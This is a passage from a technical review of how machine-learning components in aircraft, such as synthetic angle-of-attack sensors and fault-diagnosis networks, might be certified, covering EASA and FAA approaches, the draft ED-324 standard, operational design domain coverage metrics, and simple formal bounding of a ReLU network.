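This is a good answer to a demand for a measured failure rate, but it doesn't supply the evidence used for conventional software instead: written requirements, a design that people can review, and coverage that exposes surplus code. Above level D, a network has at best the written requirements. AVSI concluded that the current standards are still necessary for learned components but not sufficient.

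Littlewood and Strigini do not accept the argument for ordinary software either. In their 2011 article they complain that people had cited their earlier paper to defend the existing standard, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, it is right to certify without demonstrating it. They reply that good practice makes a program more likely to have no dangerous faults but does not establish any particular failure rate, and that the industry has collected little data on how well its practices work.

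Their 1993 paper includes a formula for judging a development method by its record. If the method has succeeded in all n of its past projects and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and one gives 67%. Conventional avionics has a record of projects going back decades. Levy and Perl say that no commercial airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX accidents fit that claim only if the fault lay in MCAS's requirements and not in its code. Certified neural networks have almost no record to use in the formula.

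System architecture does more than the development process to help assure a neural network. AVSI suggests pairing a learned component with a conventionally built monitor that can reject its output, so that the safety argument rests mainly on code suited to DO-178C. This works only if the monitor can recognise a dangerous output in time and the aircraft has a safe fallback.

Cofer argues that simplicity can also make up for lost traceability. If a network has only a few sensor inputs, each with a known range, he thinks developers could justify its use even at level A, through mathematical proof or extremely dense testing. The number of test combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 test values for each input, a network with three inputs has a million combinations, and Lerro and Battipede's network, with 16 inputs, has 10³².

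## What do aviation authorities now ask of a learned component?

EASA has proposed general rules for artificial intelligence, the FAA decides one application at a time, and SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard that both authorities could adopt. All of them are starting with networks that do not change in service and whose failure would do limited harm. A network that advises mechanics therefore has a path to approval, but one whose error could crash an airliner does not yet. Cofer would consider a simple network even at level A, but no authority has gone that far.

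### EASA's levels and building blocks

EASA sorts systems by how much they decide and how much control people keep. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four main levels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the agency's plans, gives the subdivisions. The examples below are invented and all concern a faulty angle-of-attack vane.

| Level | Role of the system | Example |
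|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts old vane recordings for an archive |
| 1A | Assists a person | Highlights odd vane readings for a mechanic |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Ranks the likely faults and suggests a repair |
| 2A and 2B | Cooperates or collaborates with a person, and may act under supervision | Switches to another vane while the crew supervises |
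| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Switches vanes unsupervised, and the crew can switch back |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Switches vanes, and the crew cannot switch back |

EASA told Halldale that a system's effect on safety is a separate criterion from these levels for how much assurance it needs, as it is for conventional systems. For example, a cockpit display that only informs the pilots is at Level 1, but misleading attitude information on both primary displays can be catastrophic.

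A synthetic sensor is hard to classify under these levels. It makes no decisions and no person uses it directly, which suggests Level 0. But Level 0 excludes any link to a decision, and a flight computer may push the nose down in response to the sensor's output. A developer would probably have to classify the whole function, including how the flight computer uses that output.

EASA's framework has four parts, which it calls building blocks. Trustworthiness analysis comes first and establishes what the system is for, what level it works at and what could go wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the other three:

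- AI assurance covers data, training and testing, along with explanations for engineers and recordings of what the system did in service.
- Human factors covers what users need to work with the system safely, such as training, timely explanations and a workable way to override it.
- Safety risk mitigation adds safeguards where engineers cannot fully understand the network.

The core of AI assurance is learning assurance, which extends ordinary development assurance to errors in the data and training. It also calls for evidence that the network performs as specified on inputs not used in training.

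### One network through the W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V shape. Engineers work down from aircraft requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The V has no place for data and training, so EASA adds a second V for them, making a W. The agency's 283-page concept paper from 2024 sets out the guidance.

Suppose a company develops a network that reads recorded flights on the ground and labels each vane healthy, stuck or drifting. Its developers would go through roughly these steps:

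1. Define the task. They state who will use the labels, what decisions the labels affect, and which aircraft and flight conditions the network covers. Safety engineers work out the worst effect of a wrong label.
2. Set measurable requirements. For example, the network must catch 95% of drifts larger than 2° and wrongly flag fewer than 1 healthy flight in 10,000.
3. Prepare the data. They collect flights from all the stated conditions, check the labels, and keep the training, tuning and test data independent of one another.
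4. Train the network. They record the data, software and settings behind each version, so that an auditor can trace how they produced it.
5. Verify the trained network. They run it on the test data, estimate how much worse it could do on new data, and check whether small errors in the readings change its labels. Mathematical proof can help here, as EASA and Collins Aerospace explored in their ForMuLA project.
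6. Convert the network for the computer that will run it, and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
7. Test the converted network within the complete system. Ordinary software methods cover the code.
8. Monitor it in service. If its performance falls, they retrain it on the ground and repeat the steps that the change affects.

Several of the studies described earlier would have had difficulty meeting these requirements. Li and colleagues did not report keeping neighbouring stretches of flight in the same data set, as step 3 requires. Step 8 requires workshop reports on the parts that mechanics removed, which Bristow never obtained for its helicopters.

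The hardest part may be showing that the network meets the requirements in step 2. By the 3/n rule, confirming the false-alarm limit with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 healthy flights without a false alarm, which a large airline can supply within weeks. Confirming that the network catches 95% of drifts takes about 60 drifting vanes without a miss. A laboratory can easily produce that many by inserting artificial faults, but 60 real cases are hard to collect.

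EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* explains that the agency's concept papers set objectives in several areas before researchers had found practicable ways to meet them. EASA set up the MLEAP project to recommend some methods, including ways to judge whether data are complete and whether a network will generalise.

### What the European proposal would require

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with accepted ways of meeting them. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and builds on the concept paper. By EASA's account in Halldale, organisations would have to:

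- define the conditions in which each system will work, and show that the training, validation and test data represent them
- trace where the data came from, control their quality and keep the data sets independent
- set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records that investigators can use
- make the system's operation explainable enough for users to understand its limits and step in safely
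- do all learning offline, and introduce each update through a controlled and documented change.

The regulatory affairs team at CAE, a flight training company, adds that applicants would need a risk assessment covering ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI. The ban on learning in operation would exclude Hager and colleagues' magnetic navigation system, however well it performed on recorded data, because its weights change throughout the flight.

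EASA also says it will limit the criticality of AI systems at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its concept paper excludes learned components that contain anything at level A or B.

EASA wrote the proposal to take account of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as data, records, human oversight and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules must take them into account.

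In July 2026 the EU amended both laws through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation moves the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it only to improve efficiency or convenience (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

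By that test, a network sold to find cracking gears has a safety function, but a network sold only to reduce delays does not, even if it analyses the same vibration data. Aviation's own classification depends instead on what a failure could cause, so a developer cannot lower an assurance level by describing the product differently.

The outcome of EASA's consultation is still open. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* announced a three-month comment period, but EASA's comment system shows four months, ending on 10 March 2026. Six months later, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses to the comments.

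EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation, but it had not appeared when Ryan reported in September. The delay affects maintenance in particular. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the continuing airworthiness regulation, which governs maintenance, among those that need adapting. Until it is adapted, the specifications have no direct connection to the rules that a maintenance organisation follows.

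The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to part of the approach. It told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable. Taken literally, requiring identical standards would exclude almost every neural network above level D, because nobody can trace the weights to requirements as DO-178C expects. If the association means the same level of safety, shown by different evidence, then EASA has the same aim and the disagreement is over whether that evidence is good enough.

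### The joint industry standard

Authorities usually accept an industry standard as one way for developers to meet the rules, as they do with DO-178C for software. The planned equivalent for learned components is ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes a draft of the standard.

The draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. For the vane network, this would include the program that divides recordings into windows and scales the readings. A mistake in that program, such as treating knots as metres per second, could make the labels wrong even though the network's weights are unchanged. The existing standards still apply to the system that contains the constituent and to the software and hardware that run it.

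The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only up to level C. The vane classifier qualifies, and so does a network that predicts exhaust temperature, because the measured temperature is the right answer. An autoencoder trained on unlabelled flights and the mixture models in the North Sea helicopter trial would normally count as unsupervised and fall outside the standard. EASA's proposal addresses unsupervised learning, so developers of many anomaly detectors could face European requirements without an agreed industry method for meeting them.

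The presentation says that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also says that safety in machine learning means meeting set performance thresholds, with some error accepted. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its requirement, not that every output is right. If the requirement allows 1% of angle-of-attack readings to be off by more than 1°, a network producing 25 readings a second could meet it while making 15 such errors a minute. Engineers would have to show that the rest of the system can tolerate those errors, even if all 15 occur in a row.

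The work has taken longer than planned. The joint committee began in 2019, and an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a later target of 31 December 2026.

Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by the end of June 2027, along with a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward instead of from examples with known answers. EASA (2026) has published a draft third concept paper that covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems. The comment period closed on 12 August.

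None of the systems described here depends on reinforcement learning, so leaving it until later affects them little. The lack of guidance for levels A and B matters far more, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no equivalent draft rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, keeps existing certification processes unless they are clearly inadequate. It limits the first approvals to "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, as opposed to "learning" systems, which keep changing. It says developers should start with less critical functions and gain experience in lower-risk operations, such as uncrewed aircraft or cargo flights. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design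 it.

When existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this "applications first" and contrast it with EASA's "standards first". EASA tells developers in advance what it expects, though it has asked for some things nobody yet knew how to show. The FAA works out what to require on a real product, but the next applicant may have to negotiate again.

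The authorities also have different worries about ED-324. EASA's main concern is whether it will arrive in time to support the European rules. The FAA thinks the draft says too much about how developers build a network and too little about evaluating the finished one. It has named six characteristics for which it expects developers to set requirements and provide evidence. For a network that estimates angle of attack, they would raise questions like these:

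| Characteristic | Question |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do the outputs match the angles in the development data? |
| Behaviour | What does the network output inside its operating conditions, and outside them? |
| Expected error | How large an error should engineers expect in use? |
| Confidence | How good is the calculated output, in statistical terms? |
| Sensitivity | How far does the angle move if the airspeed reading changes by one knot? |
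| Data completeness | Do the data cover the valid values of the inputs? |

The FAA's concern is reasonable because a well-documented process can still produce a bad network. But the FAA's measurements also depend on process. Measured precision means little if the test data overlap with the training data. Checking each input's range is also not enough to show that the data are complete. In rising air, Brandl and Battipede's network passed such a check but gave a wrong estimate.

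Neither approach establishes how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA and industry, identifies the kinds of evidence that a fixed network needs, including evidence about its requirements, data, performance, conversion into executable form and integration into the aircraft. It does not specify how much evidence each level of criticality requires. A developer can therefore provide every kind of evidence and still not know whether the authority will accept the result.

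Bezzecchi and colleagues want the two authorities to accept each other's findings and run joint pilot projects, because certifying a network twice could make it uneconomic. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, would all benefit. A second, separate review adds expense but might also catch more errors.

### What has approval so far

The clearest case is the Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes, which uses a compact network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose it as a trial partly because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so it needed only level D. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training, along with test results.

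The FAA then approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for several types of equipment. An issue paper settles the method, but the equipment still needs its own approval. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

In Europe, EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022) set a special condition, which adds requirements for new technology that existing rules do not cover. EASA issued it because the rules for small aeroplanes lacked adequate provisions on explainability and ethics. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent work, and no approved airborne system. The Collins agreement shows that a network can pass the American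 process at level D, but it is weak evidence about a network that supplies flight data. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion, whereas a flight computer may act on a wrong angle immediately.

### From maintenance adviser to flight data

For tools that airlines and maintenance organisations use, EASA proposes to base the need for qualification (formal evidence that a tool is fit for its purpose) on whether anyone checks the output. If people verify the output fully and independently, the tool may not need qualification. If they rely on unchecked output in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk.

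A diagnostic network can pass this test for some outputs and fail it for others. Mechanics can check a vane whenever the network labels it faulty. When the network labels a vane healthy, nobody looks, except at inspections that would have taken place anyway. The same vane network could therefore face very different demands:

| Use | What could catch a wrong "healthy" label | Likely demands |
|---|---|---|
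| Advises mechanics, with all inspections kept | The next inspection or a cockpit warning | Possibly no qualification |
| Replaces an inspection | Perhaps nothing until the vane causes trouble | Qualification in proportion to the risk |
| Warns the crew in flight | Other instruments, if the crew notices a conflict | Airborne assurance at a level set by the worst effect |
| Chooses the vane that the flight controls use | Only another automatic check, in time to help | Level A if an error could be catastrophic on an airliner |

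The draft joint standard covers airborne systems and air traffic management, so it does not directly help with the first two uses. For the last use, level A exceeds the limit set by both the standard and EASA's guidance.

Moving the network into the aircraft also makes its task harder, because it has only the readings up to that moment and may have to produce a result within a second. On the ground, it can process a complete flight and raise an alarm only after three flights out of four look suspicious. Evidence that it worked well on complete recordings would not show that it works well in flight.

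Adding a separate safety monitor may not let a developer avoid the limit. Conventional system standards sometimes allow a lower assurance level for one part when an independent part protects against its errors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow such a reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Developers who follow AVSI's suggestion to pair a network with conventional code will need to know how far this applies to a monitor outside the learned component.

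Learned components could be used sooner on small aircraft. The limit applies to the assurance level, not directly to the severity of a failure, and on the lightest aircraft the FAA asks only for level C even when a failure would be catastrophic. The first issue of ED-324 could therefore cover a synthetic angle-of-attack sensor on such an aircraft. The sensor would still have to meet the numerical limit on erroneous outputs, which Lerro and Battipede's system did not meet even without counting the network's own errors.

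## How are the operating conditions described and covered with data?

In its guidance, EASA expects developers to write down the conditions in which a network must work, called its operational design domain (ODD), and to show that their data cover those conditions. For a network that diagnoses sensor faults, the conditions include broken sensors, which complicates almost every way of measuring coverage.

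### Writing the description

EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions a whole system must handle and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those its learned component must handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ODD needs finer detail because developers derive their data requirements from it. Carmakers use "ODD" for the system-level description, so its meaning can differ between papers.

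*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters that describe operating conditions into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as wind and temperature. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and angle of attack. System health parameters cover whether the component must cope with wear, failed sensors or damaged parts. Each parameter gets a range and, where it matters, a distribution of how often each value occurs.

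Here is part of an invented ODD for the network that labels vanes healthy, stuck or drifting, on an airliner with two vanes:

| Parameter | Range | Relations and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 41,000 feet | Above 20,000 feet only with flaps up |
| Mach number | 0.2 to 0.82 | Below 0.5 only under 30,000 feet |
| True angle of attack | −3° to 16° | Depends on weight, speed, air density, load and flaps |
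| Flight phase | Lift-off to touchdown | No taxiing, because slow air does not align the vanes |
| Sensor health | At most one faulty vane | Airspeed probe and its heater must work |
| Fault modes | Stuck at any angle, or drifting by 0.1° to 5° per hour | No other faults |

Without the last column, the table would cover every combination of values within the ranges, most of which the aircraft can never reach. Another part of the system must handle the excluded conditions. For example, ice can affect a vane and the airspeed probe together, and this network is not required to give a correct label when it does.

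### Inside, at the edge and outside

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the boundaries with a component used during take-off, at Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. In their example, the developers have too little data from runways below sea level, so they restrict the network itself to altitudes of at least 0 feet. From the network's point of view, the data then fall into these categories:

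| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | An error moves a point into the ODD | The same point with its altitude entered as 2,000 feet |
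| Novelty | Seems to be inside, but the ODD omits a parameter that matters | Take-off in much warmer air than in the training data |

Some corners of the ODD are impossible to reach. For example, no aircraft stands at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the take-off limit of Mach 0.4, so the developers must either exclude these aircraft or raise the limit and collect more data.

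Inliers and novelties are harder to deal with because they pass a range check. The rising air that caused errors in Brandl and Battipede's network was a novelty. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if a monitor could detect a novelty in flight, its developers would already have included the missing parameter in the ODD. Developers therefore have to look for missing parameters during development and in service records. Cross-checking against a different kind of input can expose some inliers.

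Nominal data can come from a faulty aircraft. For a network that must detect stuck vanes, data from a vane stuck in mid-cruise are nominal.

### Counting the combinations

Lerro and Battipede's synthetic sensor has 16 inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten bands gives 10¹⁶ combinations, so ten million samples can cover at most one in a billion of them. An aircraft that recorded a new combination 25 times a second would need about 13 million years to record them all.

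Most combinations of input bands are physically impossible. For example, in steady flight with the flaps up, weight, airspeed, air density and load determine the angle of attack through the lift equation. When other inputs determine an input in this way, only one or two of its ten bands are possible for each combination of the others, which reduces the number of combinations by up to a factor of ten. Six such relations could leave 10¹⁰ combinations, still a thousand times the number of samples.

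But a fault breaks these relations. Suppose an airliner slows down in level flight while one vane stays stuck at 3°. The aircraft's readings then combine a low speed, a normal load and a small angle, which a healthy aircraft could not produce with its flaps up. A developer who deleted this combination as impossible would remove the evidence of the fault.

The solution is to apply the laws of physics to the aircraft's true state and then apply the faults to the readings. With 1,000 possible flight states, two vanes, two kinds of fault and ten sizes of each, there are 40,000 faulty cases and 1,000 healthy ones, which is a manageable number. Each case also has to last long enough for the true angle to change, because a stuck vane looks healthy until then.

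### Measuring how much the data cover

In 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published three methods for defining an operational design domain (ODD) or checking data against one. They tried all three on simulated encounters between aircraft, and none of the tests involved fault diagnosis.

One method counts combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft:

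1. They divided its five inputs into bands, giving 55,296,000 combinations.
2. They gave the previous advice and the other aircraft's climb rate one band each, which left 192,000.
3. They removed combinations that they judged could not lead to a collision. At a maximum of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft with τ seconds left can only get within 100 feet of the other's altitude if the gap is now less than about 100 + 53τ feet. With six seconds left, that is 420 feet. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations.
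4. They counted a combination as covered if it contained at least one recorded point.

Nearly two million rows of simulation data covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.6% of the total. This low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were run for another purpose. The useful result is a list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which developers can turn into new simulations.

The reduction may drop some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues say it keeps them all. Most of the reduction came from the second step, which is not based on physics. The previous advice is still an input, so the system could be right after one piece of advice and wrong after another. The third step assumes that aircraft moving apart will keep doing so, but bad advice could turn one back towards the other. A combination also counts as covered even if the system's output for it is wrong,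 which is why Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient.

They also review geometric measures. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the samples, so using it to measure coverage includes any gaps in the middle of the data. Drawing a sphere around each sample can give a coverage above 100%. Kernel density estimation, which estimates how dense the data are at each point, works better with many dimensions and can locate the sparse regions.

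A more modest target is to cover every pair of bands. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance. Sixteen inputs form 120 pairs, and with 100 combinations of bands per pair, there are only 12,000 combinations to cover. But pairwise coverage can miss a dangerous combination of three conditions. The data might include low speed with flaps up, low speed in a hard turn with flaps down, and a fast hard turn with flaps up. These cases cover every pair of the three conditions but leave out a slow, hard turn with flaps up, which could stall the aircraft.

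### Checking the proportions

Data can fill every band and still be unrepresentative because the proportions are wrong. The usual check is the chi-squared test. For n samples, with Qᵢ of them in band i and an expected share of pᵢ, it calculates

χ² = Σ (Qᵢ − npᵢ)² / npᵢ

and rejects the data if χ² is too large. The trouble is that χ² grows with n. Suppose two bands should each hold half the data, but one holds 50.5%. With 1,000 samples, χ² is 0.1 and the data pass, since the limit is 3.84. With a million samples in the same proportions, χ² is 100 and they fail. Stefani and colleagues found that the test rejected every parameter in their large data set, including one whose distribution almost exactly matched the target.

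They replaced it with two measures of how large the mismatch is:

V = √(χ² / n)

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the observed share. In the example, V is 0.01 for both sample sizes. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is most sensitive to missing data. A band that should hold 10% of the data but holds 1% adds 0.23 to D. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating V above 0.4 or D above 0.5 as a failure, though no authority has adopted these limits.

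The difference in altitude between the two aircraft shows why proportions matter. The data spanned 93% of this variable's range and filled 90% of its bands, but most of the values were within 500 feet of zero. D was 1.04, a clear failure, while V was 0.17, which was rated good.

However, the reported V values do not fit the published formula. For the well-matched parameter, V was 0.0013. With fewer than two million samples, the formula then puts χ² below 3.4. With 100 bands, the test rejects the data only if χ² exceeds about 123, so it could not have rejected them here. The figures make sense if the calculation also divided χ² by 99, the number of bands minus one, as the paper's discussion implies. In that case, the published formula would give a V of about 1.7 for the altitude difference, and the data would fail on both measures.

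The result also depends on the target distribution. Stefani and colleagues assumed a broad bell curve for the altitude difference, but acknowledge that real encounters cluster near zero. Data from real traffic would provide a better target. For a diagnostic network, fleet records could provide the target for flight conditions, but they contain too few faults to show how often each size of drift occurs.

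The closest example to fault diagnosis is EASA and Collins Aerospace's ForMuLA project, which examined data for a network that predicts remaining useful life. Both papers by Stefani and colleagues describe it. The project team used chi-squared and similar tests to check whether the lengths of flight phases followed normal distributions, and found that a test could reject data that appeared to fit on a graph. To check completeness, the team tabulated mission types against operating environments and inspected the table by eye.

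### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Instead of asking experts to write the ODD, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded conditions. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each recorded point aᵢ a score that is 1 at the point and falls with distance: sᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²). The width w is large where points are close together and small where they are isolated.
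2. Combine the scores: s(x) = 1 − Π (1 − sᵢ(x)). If three nearby points give a condition scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, its total is 0.8.
3. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores too high, narrow the width that contributes most, and repeat until the score is low enough.
4. Use valid points held back from the first step to set a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share, such as 10%.

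The method follows curved and hollow shapes that a convex hull would fill in. In one test, Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the VerticalCAS data and checked whether each method treated points there as inside the ODD. The hull accepted 55% of them, while the new method accepted 4%, or 0.6% when it also received examples from that region.

They also compared its boundaries with the known ODDs of VerticalCAS and a similar system that gives horizontal advice. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were valid. But at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for VerticalCAS and 46% for the other system, because the recordings contained no data from much of either ODD. The 10% limit applies only to conditions that resemble the recordings.

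More dimensions may be a problem for the synthetic sensor, which has 16 inputs. On a sparse artificial example with five parameters and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived region and the true one was at most 3% of their combined volume with the default rule for the widths, compared with up to 59% with another setting.

Drawing the ODD around the data is also circular. The data will then cover the ODD almost by definition, but this doesn't show that they cover the conditions the aircraft will meet. Christensen and colleagues accept that the boundary shows where data are dense, and that it may include unsafe conditions and exclude safe ones. They offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement. Its best use could be to compare this boundary with the one experts draw. A condition that only the experts include needs more data, and one that only the recordings include may indicate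 an error in the written ODD.

A boundary drawn around healthy flights would also exclude most faults. If a monitor used that boundary to decide which readings reach a diagnostic network, it would block most of the readings the network is meant to diagnose.

### Keeping the test data independent

Good coverage is of little use if the training and test data come from the same flight, as may have happened in Li and colleagues' study. If a developer shuffles 30-second windows that start every half second and keeps a fifth for testing, about 96% of the test windows will have a training window that starts half a second earlier or later. A program that only looked up the most similar training window could score very well without learning anything about faults.

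Putting all the data from a flight in the same set prevents this, but may not be enough. A vane that drifts for a month produces many flights with the same fault, and a network can learn that vane's peculiarities. Developers have to split the data according to what they want to show. To show that a network works on other aircraft, they must keep all the flights of some aircraft out of training, and to show that it detects unfamiliar faults, they must leave out whole kinds of fault. They also need a third data set for tuning.

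Independence also determines how much a good result shows. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 windows from three faulty vanes, and the network detects all three faults. A network that missed 63% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of detecting all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With 95% confidence, the test therefore shows only that the network misses fewer than 63% of such faults, however many windows the test set contains.

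The coverage methods do not test for any of this. Stefani and colleagues state that they assume the data sets are independent of one another.

### What artificial faults can and cannot replace

Because real faults are scarce, developers usually make their own by altering healthy recordings. They hold a vane's reading constant to imitate a stuck vane, or add a slowly growing error to imitate drift. This supplies any number of faults in every flight phase, with perfect labels, and it is a good way to find the smallest drift that a network can detect. It has several weaknesses:

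- The rest of the recording stays healthy. On the 737 MAX, a false angle also affected the displays, the stick shaker and MCAS, but altering one column of a recording reproduces no such effects.
- Artificial faults can be too clean. A reading held at exactly 4.000° has no electrical noise, so a network may learn to detect the missing noise and then overlook a real stuck vane.
- The score depends on the faults that the developers chose. A test made up mostly of 10° errors is easier than one made up mostly of 1° errors.
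- Nobody injects a fault they have not thought of. A list of stuck, drifting and noisy vanes would not include the repeated spikes on Qantas flight 72.

A simulator that includes the flight controls can reproduce the aircraft's response, which removes the first weakness if the simulator is accurate. Having a separate team design the test faults helps with the other weaknesses, because otherwise the network may only learn to recognise faults produced by its own developers' program. The few real faults are most valuable in the final test, where they can show whether success on artificial faults carries over to real ones.

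### What MLEAP recommended

Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out EASA's two-year MLEAP project and reported in May 2024. They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and tested methods for assessing them. No method could isolate even some of the factors, so every method needed expert interpretation. MLEAP therefore recommends combining several methods, using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained network's errors to show where more data are needed.

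The project also found that developers have to trade representativeness against coverage of rare cases. If one flight in 10,000 has a faulty vane, a network trained on representative data could label every vane healthy and be right 99.99% of the time. Training data therefore need extra examples of faults, but a test of false alarms needs healthy flights in realistic proportions.

MLEAP found that theoretical bounds on generalisation could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures tended to improve as performance on new data got worse. The project recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and a study of the errors. If a network is 95% accurate, engineers should find out where the other 5% of cases lie and whether the rest of the system can handle them. MLEAP also lists poorly divided data sets as a common mistake.

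MLEAP's development process has six steps. Developers check the data, design the network, then train and evaluate it. They return to the data if the network misses its targets, and otherwise test it in its intended environment. They repeat the checks whenever the system's requirements change. Like the draft joint standard, the process assumes supervised learning.

The project's three use cases were a network that transcribed air traffic controllers' speech, one that found dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and one that reproduced collision-avoidance tables for drones. None involved diagnosing faults from sensor readings. Developers can check the collision-avoidance network against every entry in the tables, which give the right answers. People can correct labels for the other two by replaying a recording or looking at a photograph again. Labels for fault diagnosis can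 be harder to check. For example, someone has to take a gearbox apart to confirm that a bearing was worn.

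## What can be proved about a diagnostic network?

Testing checks a network only at separate points, and the network can go wrong between them even when the tests cover the operating conditions well. A verifier is a program that calculates what a network can output over a whole region of inputs. If every possible output is acceptable, the developers have a proof that covers every input in the region, tested or not.

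### Bounding a network by hand

Many networks use a simpler unit than the S-shaped curve in Lerro and Battipede's. It outputs its weighted sum z if z is positive, and zero otherwise. Engineers call it a ReLU and write it max(0, z). Here is an invented network with two inputs and two such units, which measures how far two angle-of-attack vanes disagree:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

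y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an alarm sounds when y exceeds 3°, and the developers want to prove that it stays silent whenever both vanes read between 4° and 6°. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of numbers:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 4 − 6 = −2 and 6 − 4 = 2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. Each unit replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2.
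3. The output y therefore lies between 0 and 4.

This bound is sound, meaning that the true output can never exceed it, but it is too loose to settle the question. It allows h₁ and h₂ to be 2 at the same time, which is impossible because one of them is always zero. Cutting each input's range in half and repeating the calculation gives a better answer:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
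| 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 4 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |

The four boxes cover the whole region, so y never exceeds 2° and the alarm does not sound. If the alarm limit were 1.5°, further splitting could not produce a proof, because readings of 4° and 6° give an output of 2°. Such an input is called a counterexample, and finding one refutes the property.

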